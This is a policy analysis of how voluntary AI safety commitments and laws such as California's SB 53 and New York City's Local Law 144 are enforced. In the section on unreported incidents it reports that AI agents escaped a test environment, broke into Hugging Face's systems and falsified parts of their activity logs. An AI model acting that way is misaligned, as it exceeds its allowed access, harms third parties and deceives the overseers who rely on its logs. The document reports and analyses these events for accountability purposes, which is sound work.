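The case against Everalbum, a Californian photo storage company, shows how the FTC uses this law against companies that break promises about data. Everalbum told users that its app would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on. According to the FTC's complaint of January 2021, the feature was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. It used faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology for business customers.

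Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice under section 5, but the FTC can seek penalties from a company that violates an earlier order. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

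Everalbum's promises were specific enough to be proven false. A promise to "commit generally" to advancing privacy is much harder to prove broken, because a single privacy project would fulfill it. The FTC also generally ignores exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously ("puffery") and honest opinions whose source and limits consumers understand.

A seller is still liable for a vague claim if reasonable consumers could take it in two ways and one of them is false. The policy statement also describes a company that advertised a television antenna as an "electronic miracle". The FTC rejected the defence that this was puffery, because the phrase made the company's other exaggerated claims more believable. Similarly, an AI company could not excuse false details about its access controls by saying it had promised only "robust" security.

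Most of the White House commitments face two further obstacles. A promise to a government is not obviously a claim to consumers, although it may become one if the company repeats it in its marketing. The FTC would also need evidence of what happens inside the company. Everalbum's users could look for the setting in their app, but users cannot check who has access to a model's weights, so an employee would probably have to report a violation.

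Deception law also gives companies a reason to resist the study's first recommendation. The more precisely a company describes what it will do, the easier it is to prove the description false, and a company that promises nothing avoids this risk. Voluntary commitments will therefore probably stay vague unless a government insists on precision.

### The commitments after the Biden administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that the revocation did not undo the commitments. Two months later, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Anthropic had deleted the commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had noticed the change. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark responded that the company still intended to honour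 them.

Anthropic still has a web page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, a practice that the 2025 study recommended to other companies. The July 2026 version covers risk assessment, cybersecurity and public reporting, all subjects of the White House commitments. It lists related pledges under these headings, such as the G7's code of conduct and the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but not the White House commitments themselves.

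It is unclear whether the commitments still apply. Companies intended to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but the text does not specify which country's regulations count or who decides. California's SB 53, which binds developers to their own safety frameworks, overlaps with some of the commitments but not others, such as watermarking. A company could argue that the remaining commitments had expired, and no one has the authority to decide whether it is right.

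The commitments showed most of the signs that Floridi associates with soft law that leads to binding rules. They had an end point, named the companies responsible and required some public reporting, and the White House called them a first step towards binding obligations. But they lacked a timeline, and no comprehensive federal law followed. This supports the view that the wording of soft law matters less than whether a legislature acts on it.

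### Were the Seoul commitments better kept?

In May 2024, 16 companies signed a new set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The introduction to the text (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024) repeats the eight White House commitments almost word for word. The text then adds a more specific promise that, before the next summit, in France in February 2025, each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks. The framework would define thresholds at which risks become intolerable. "In the extreme", companies would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

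Outside groups could easily check whether companies had published their frameworks by the deadline, and they soon did. Days after the French summit, The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. The test was strict, since a company that published a framework could still fail.

More companies complied later. By late 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed frameworks from 12 companies in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six signatories had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, bringing the total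 to eight out of 20, and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Eight of the ten companies that had also signed the White House commitments published one, compared with four of the other ten.

The deadline may well have had some effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the 12 frameworks in 2025. But Anthropic had published its framework in 2023, before anyone asked for one at a summit, and by 2025 some companies were also preparing for new laws.

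Publishing a framework is little evidence of its quality. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These scores can't be compared with the 53% average on the White House commitments, because they measure frameworks against good practice, while the 53% measures companies against their own promises. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

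The promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high is the most demanding part of the Seoul text, and it has held up less well. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Anthropic had dropped its own 2023 promise to stop training a model, and not to deploy it, if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which has no exception for competition. However, the Seoul text allows companies' approaches to "evolve" if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic gave its reasons. Its July 2026 web page still lists the Seoul commitments alongside the revised policy.

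Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies Bovens's definition of accountability to the White House and Seoul commitments and to companies' own safety policies. He rates them "failing" because companies decide what to disclose and no body can make them justify their decisions or impose consequences. This is one researcher's rating, and it is slightly too harsh on information, since anyone could see which companies had missed the Seoul deadline. Bad publicity is also a consequence in Bovens's sense. But the groups that tracked the frameworks had no power to demand an explanation from Mistral AI or any other company, and the governments that had received the promises did not publish a tally on the official page. That page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was last updated on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline,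 to add new signatories.

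## California's SB 53, which binds developers to their own safety frameworks

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, it would have required developers to undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut down their models. Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations, which Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, used for SB 53. An analysis for the California Legislature called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

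SB 53 requires large developers to have the kind of safety framework that companies had promised at the Seoul summit. Each developer decides which risks are too high and what to do about them, and is then legally required to follow its framework. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models.

### Who owes which duties

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

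| Duty | Who owes it | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Permanent, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish any material change, with a justification | Large developers | Within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones must summarise their risk assessments | By the day of deployment |
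| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers; for large ones, the ban extends to statements about following their framework | Permanent |

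SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers. A start-up that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns $400 million a year has to report serious incidents, yet the law sets no penalty if it doesn't.

Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law does not specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a company that ignores its framework for three months has committed one violation or ninety. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the penalty does little to deter such large companies. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year, and at that rate the company would take in $1 million in less than half an hour.

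Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it;
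- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

Bias and privacy, which the White House commitments mentioned, are outside the law's scope.

### What a framework has to contain

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The requirement to "comply with" the framework makes the developer's otherwise voluntary commitments legally binding. To prove a violation of this requirement, the attorney general only has to show that the developer did not follow its own framework, whereas the FTC in a deception case must show that consumers were likely to be misled.

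The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards based on its risk assessments;
4. reviewing those assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
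5. using outside assessors;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure that its staff carry out these processes;
10. managing risks from its own internal use of models, including models that get around oversight.

The list of topics is fairly complete, but a developer only has to describe its approach to each one. A company could arguably cover the topic of outside assessors by writing that it rarely uses them.

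Adopting a standard is also optional under SB 53, which names none. A developer can write that it considers relevant standards where appropriate, which commits it to very little. But if its framework says it follows ISO/IEC 42001, it has to do so, because SB 53 requires it to comply with its own framework. The attorney general could then enforce the standard against that developer. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep references to standards vague.

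Developers also choose their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk begins at 51 people killed or seriously injured. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many lesser harms. But a company that applied such a high threshold to all its decisions could follow its framework and still take risks that California considers catastrophic.

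### How anyone would notice a breach

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes a system in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. The verification part is much less developed. SB 53 requires no outside audit and gives no state inspector the right to examine a model.

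The public sees only part of what developers disclose under the law. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain each redaction as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years. They send summaries of risks from internal use confidentially to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. These summaries and reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office will give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized totals.

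Employees are the most likely to notice a breach. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated the law, they can tell the attorney general, and the employer may not retaliate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Engineers in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

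### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without safeguards the framework required. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's reply in the Fortune article *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

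OpenAI's framework lists four measures for models with High capability in cybersecurity, including a requirement for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the developer or sabotaging safety research. The requirement states no further condition, and the Midas Project reads it to mean that OpenAI needed these safeguards as soon as it treated the model as High and used it on a large scale internally.

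OpenAI's reading relies on the neighbouring column of the same table, which describes the risks. According to that column, a model able to get around OpenAI's controls could undermine the company's ability to manage all other risks, but the sentence begins with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous". It wrote that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both capabilities, and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

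Both readings have some support in the text. The heading above the safeguards describes them as "risk-specific", so OpenAI can reasonably argue that a safeguard is unnecessary when the risk it addresses does not arise. A separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any of the main categories. Its placement under autonomy favours OpenAI, but it mentions only High capability as a condition, which favours the Midas Project. On balance, the Midas Project's reading is more natural. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher cites two other commentators who reached the same conclusion.

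The case depends on this question of interpretation because OpenAI nearly conceded the other points. It monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged in the system card that such monitoring would not be enough for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

OpenAI had advantages that a company accused of breaking an ordinary statute would lack. It had written the text, so it could say what the text meant, and nobody outside the company was in a position to contradict it. On its reading, the duty also depended on a capability that OpenAI itself measures. The company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of computer tasks, and on its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks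 autonomously.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two capabilities differently. It classified the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. For autonomy, it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. SB 53 does not require a developer to be equally cautious about both.

It is hard to predict how a court would resolve the ambiguity. Courts can interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the state. But a framework is not a contract, and courts often give a narrow reading to laws that impose penalties, which would favour OpenAI. SB 53 has no rule on this point. Its good-faith exception covers only statements, so OpenAI could lawfully say that it had followed its framework if it reasonably but wrongly believed that it had. The duty to follow the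 framework has no such exception, so a sincere misreading would still be a breach.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by changing one sentence of its framework before the release. The framework had been public since April 2025, and SB 53 would have required the company only to publish the new text and a justification. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the potential violation was "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

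OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and it appears to have announced no decision on the accusation since. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment, this time after its models had acted without authorisation.

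### How a company can rewrite its own duty

A large developer can change its framework at any time. It must publish a justification for any material change, but no official can reject a bad one. SB 53 therefore lets a large developer weaken its framework openly, as long as the new version still covers the ten topics. A large developer would break the law if it quietly deleted its framework, as Anthropic did with the White House commitments.

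Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026. Competition was one reason, and Gallagher quotes another from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. The old version, Karnofsky said, had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding that a model had them could force a very expensive slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But any company whose own tests decide whether a costly safeguard applies will face the same pressure, as OpenAI did when it assessed the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex.

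SB 53 may not have required Anthropic to justify the change. According to Gallagher, who writes from the Midas Project's point of view, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. On this account, Anthropic was legally bound only by the vague framework, and its more detailed policy was voluntary.

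A court might not accept this separation. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that description, so a judge could decide that Anthropic has to follow both documents. Even if the policy is voluntary, Anthropic may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it could not claim to follow the policy while secretly ignoring it, though it could drop the policy.

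Gallagher concludes that companies should not write the rules that bind them. In American accounting, an independent board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board, but AI has no equivalent body. For the opposing view, Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who says SB 53's lack of prescriptive detail is arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to keep up. That is a good reason to keep technical requirements out of a statute but a weaker one for leaving them to the companies, since an expert board could also revise its standards quickly.

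### Incidents that nobody had to report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not require any of the companies to report these incidents to the state. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that OpenAI's incident "did not meet the threshold".

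A developer has to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

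All of these except deception apply only after serious harm has happened. Deception is the closest match to the July incident, since Mission Local reported that some agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing the agents' skill in cybersecurity, so the exclusion may not have applied. The state would still have needed to conclude that the deception showed a materially higher risk of a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Informed people could disagree about that, and the developer judges it first, when deciding whether to file a report.

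The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, since reports of every minor intrusion would overwhelm the office. But it is odd for a law about catastrophic risk to leave out an incident in which a developer lost control of its agents and they attacked another company. The state could learn most from incidents like this, which give warning before anyone has died.

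The public depended on what OpenAI chose to reveal. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate, but the researchers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. They could therefore explain what the agents had done, but could not judge whether the company had acted properly.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Wiener believes his vetoed bill would have covered the incident.

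Later in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. The company had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It now wanted SB 53 to cover models during training and evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but not an agent that deceived its developer without touching anyone else's systems.

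Some observers suspected that OpenAI was advertising the power of its unreleased models. A company that has already paid for better monitoring may also want its competitors to be required to pay for it. The proposal was sensible whatever the motive, but it came in the last days of California's legislative session. In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still needed to ensure that reports of serious incidents included enough information.

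Despite the gap in the reporting rules, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Attorney General's Office announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), adding that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

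The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control, but learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only a financial penalty from a developer. Under the older laws, the attorney general is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes. OpenAI did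 not have to report the incident, but that does not settle whether it followed its framework, which has to address risks from internal use.

### The New York and Illinois versions

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also agree to write and follow a safety framework.

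New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The shorter deadline will help officials respond sooner, but only to incidents that meet the law's definition.

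Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. In September 2026, California also adopted laws with standards for independent audits and assessments of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

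In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have checked how widely staff used the model, what monitoring the company had, and whether its tests of autonomy supported its conclusion. But an audit against a company's own framework can only be as strict as that framework. Gallagher thinks an audit of Anthropic's compliance framework would probably find that the company had followed it, because it requires so little.

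## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to hire an independent auditor every year to test certain hiring software for bias. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's rules prescribe the calculation, so employers cannot choose what the audit measures, whereas under California's SB 53, AI developers write their own safety frameworks. Employers that ignore the New York law face daily fines. Few employers have published an audit, and the city has made little effort to find out how many of the others were required to.

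### Which tools the law covers and what employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to any "automated employment decision tool". This is software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend candidates, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in screening them for a job or promotion. A program that ranks CVs can qualify, but a spam filter or a spreadsheet does not.

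The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and issued the final rules in April 2023. Under these rules, a tool "substantially" assists a decision only if the employer does at least one of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions from other sources, including human judgement.

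An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

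The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses a tool without a valid, published audit is a separate violation. At $1,500 a day, the fines total $547,500 a year. The total could be higher, because failing to notify a candidate is also a separate violation, and the text can be read as counting every candidate. The city can also ask a court to order an employer to comply. Local Law 144 does not give candidates a new right to sue, but they keep any right they have under other laws.

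### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 80 of the men (40%) and 56 of the women (28%). The women's impact ratio is 28% divided by 40%, or 0.70.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US federal employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is a possible sign of discrimination that deserves a closer look. The tool in the example would have had to select 64 women to reach 0.80. The city describes its calculations as consistent with the federal guidelines, but its rules do not set 0.80 or any other pass mark. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied with Local Law 144 and can keep using the tool unchanged, unless another law prevents it.

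The rules include a worked example in which an imaginary tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have a very low impact ratio of 0.33. The example shows how to report this figure but includes no instruction for the employer to act on it. It also shows that some ratios mean little, since the data include only 12 Asian women.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This comparison can miss serious bias. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But the ten highest scorers could all be men, and an employer that interviews only the top ten would interview no women.

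The audit has to cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability. In 2023, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias, which involved software that automatically rejected older applicants, a bias that Local Law 144 would not have required auditors to check for.

Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The state requires employers to tell employees about the AI but, unlike New York City, does not require a bias audit. Its law addresses the harm directly, although employees may find it hard to prove discrimination without the figures that New York requires employers to publish.

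### What students found on employers' websites

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits and notices. They trained 155 students at Cornell University and assigned them a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mainly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited employers to correct mistakes.

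| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in New York City | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because the students did not submit applications and so could not see notices emailed to applicants. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and employers in other sectors may use these tools more or less often.

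Published documents were often hard to find. Some employers put them in the footer of their website and others in a list of frequently asked questions, among privacy notices and diversity statements. The researchers found two of the audit reports only after writing to employers. Trained students struggled to find these documents even when assigned to look for them, so most job seekers are unlikely to find an audit before they apply.

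### Why a missing report does not prove a breach

Employers judge for themselves whether Local Law 144 covers their tools, and outsiders lack the information to check. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The study therefore does not show that the other 373 employers broke the law.

Two employers might use the same software for ranking CVs and show candidates the same application form, yet the law might apply to only one of them. Suppose the first gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and gives 30% each to years of experience and a recruiter's rating. The law applies because the score has the largest weight. If the second gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each, the law probably does not apply.

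Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing report or notice. Only some of them involve a breach.

| Possible explanation | Is it a breach? |
| --- | --- |
| The employer does not use an automated tool | No |
| The employer uses a tool but does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| The employer has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if the employer is wrong |
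| The employer is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| The employer has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| The employer sends notices by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit |
| The employer has put the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, because the rules require a clear and conspicuous place |

Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. That employer complied without publishing anything, so outsiders cannot distinguish it from one that secretly ignores the law.

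OpenAI had similar discretion in deciding whether its safeguards applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, but outsiders at least knew that the model existed and could read OpenAI's reasons. New York could reduce the problem by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to state whether the law covers it and why. The city could then penalise employers that stayed silent or made a false statement. It does not currently keep a central list of audits.

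### Why almost every published audit looks good

The 18 employers had published 13 different audit reports, since some used the same vendor's report. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.80. There is good reason to doubt that the published audits are typical. Wright and colleagues cite a companion study by Groves and colleagues (2024), who interviewed people in the auditing industry. Some interviewees thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have impact ratios below 0.80. Several auditing firms had clients that paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

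Auditors have a commercial interest in saying that hiring tools need more scrutiny, so their estimate of how many tools fail deserves some caution. Their reports about unpublished audits are stronger evidence, because auditors know what their own clients did. At least one employer also took down a report that showed ratios below 0.80 in two areas. The researchers do not know why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

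An employer that publishes a poor audit result, such as an impact ratio of 0.70, gives rejected applicants and the EEOC evidence they could use in a discrimination case. Such a case could cost far more than the city's fines, so the employer's lawyers may reasonably conclude that breaking Local Law 144 risks less money than complying with it. Under the law, the employers whose audits the public most needs to see therefore have the most reason to withhold them.

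The federal part of this risk has recently shrunk. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact is unconstitutional, including the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. A practice has a disparate impact when it disadvantages a group, whether or not the employer intended it. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, effective January 2027. New York's audits do not depend on the federal guidelines, because the city's own rules set out the calculation. The opinion also does not bind the courts, so employees can still bring cases. But employers now have less reason to fear a federal investigation, so they may be more willing to publish a bad ratio and less willing to fix the tool that produced it.

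### Auditing without an agreed standard

When the city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, the bias audit was "a novel and, at the time, undefined concept", according to *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025). Mayuga headed the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) when she testified. The 2023 rules specified the calculations but little else. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can also exclude data from particular periods, as long as the published summary discloses this.

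The choice of data can change an audit's result substantially. Suppose two employers of the same size use the same tool, and it selects 40% of the men at both. It selects 24% of the women at the first employer and 40% at the second, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.60 at the first and 1.00 at the second. The rules allow an auditor to combine data from several employers, and both employers can rely on the resulting audit. In the combined data, the tool selects 32% of the women, which gives a ratio of 0.80. The audit would not show the lower ratio at the first employer.

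Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sound, because one or two people can change the ratio of a very small group. But auditors left out a fifth of the ratios in the published audits under this rule, mostly those of indigenous groups. One audit, of the property company Lendlease, gave no impact ratios for race or ethnicity.

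Another difficulty is that most employers that use these tools lease them from vendors, and typically neither the employer nor its auditor can inspect the vendor's software and training data. Local Law 144 places no duties on vendors. A city can regulate employers within its borders, but it has little power over a software company based elsewhere.

Auditors are also less independent than they seem. An auditor cannot own shares in the employer, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor known for harsh reports may lose business. Researchers have caught outside air pollution auditors reporting false data. Wright and colleagues could not tell whether anything similar was happening with New York's bias audits.

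Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also found problems with the reliability of the data, the choice of metrics and the range of groups covered. They work for an auditing firm that has built software to help employers comply with the law, so they know the calculations well but have a product to promote.

A detailed technical standard could settle some of these questions, such as when auditors may combine data and what access they need. The EU has asked its standards bodies to write such standards for the AI Act. New York could also require auditors to be accredited, as many of the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 are. Neither step would help the city identify employers that should have commissioned an audit.

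### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective".

DCWP found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff later found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt write that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. The violations are unproven, and DCWP might successfully dispute some of them, but the large difference between the two counts suggests that the agency had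 not looked very closely.

DCWP found the 32 companies through publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, which had identified companies with published audits. It was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply. Its sample would not have included an employer that used a hiring tool and published nothing.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, and it received very few (two, according to Hoodline, 2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints process by calling 311, the city's public hotline, about hiring tools. Three-quarters of their calls never reached DCWP. In one case, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

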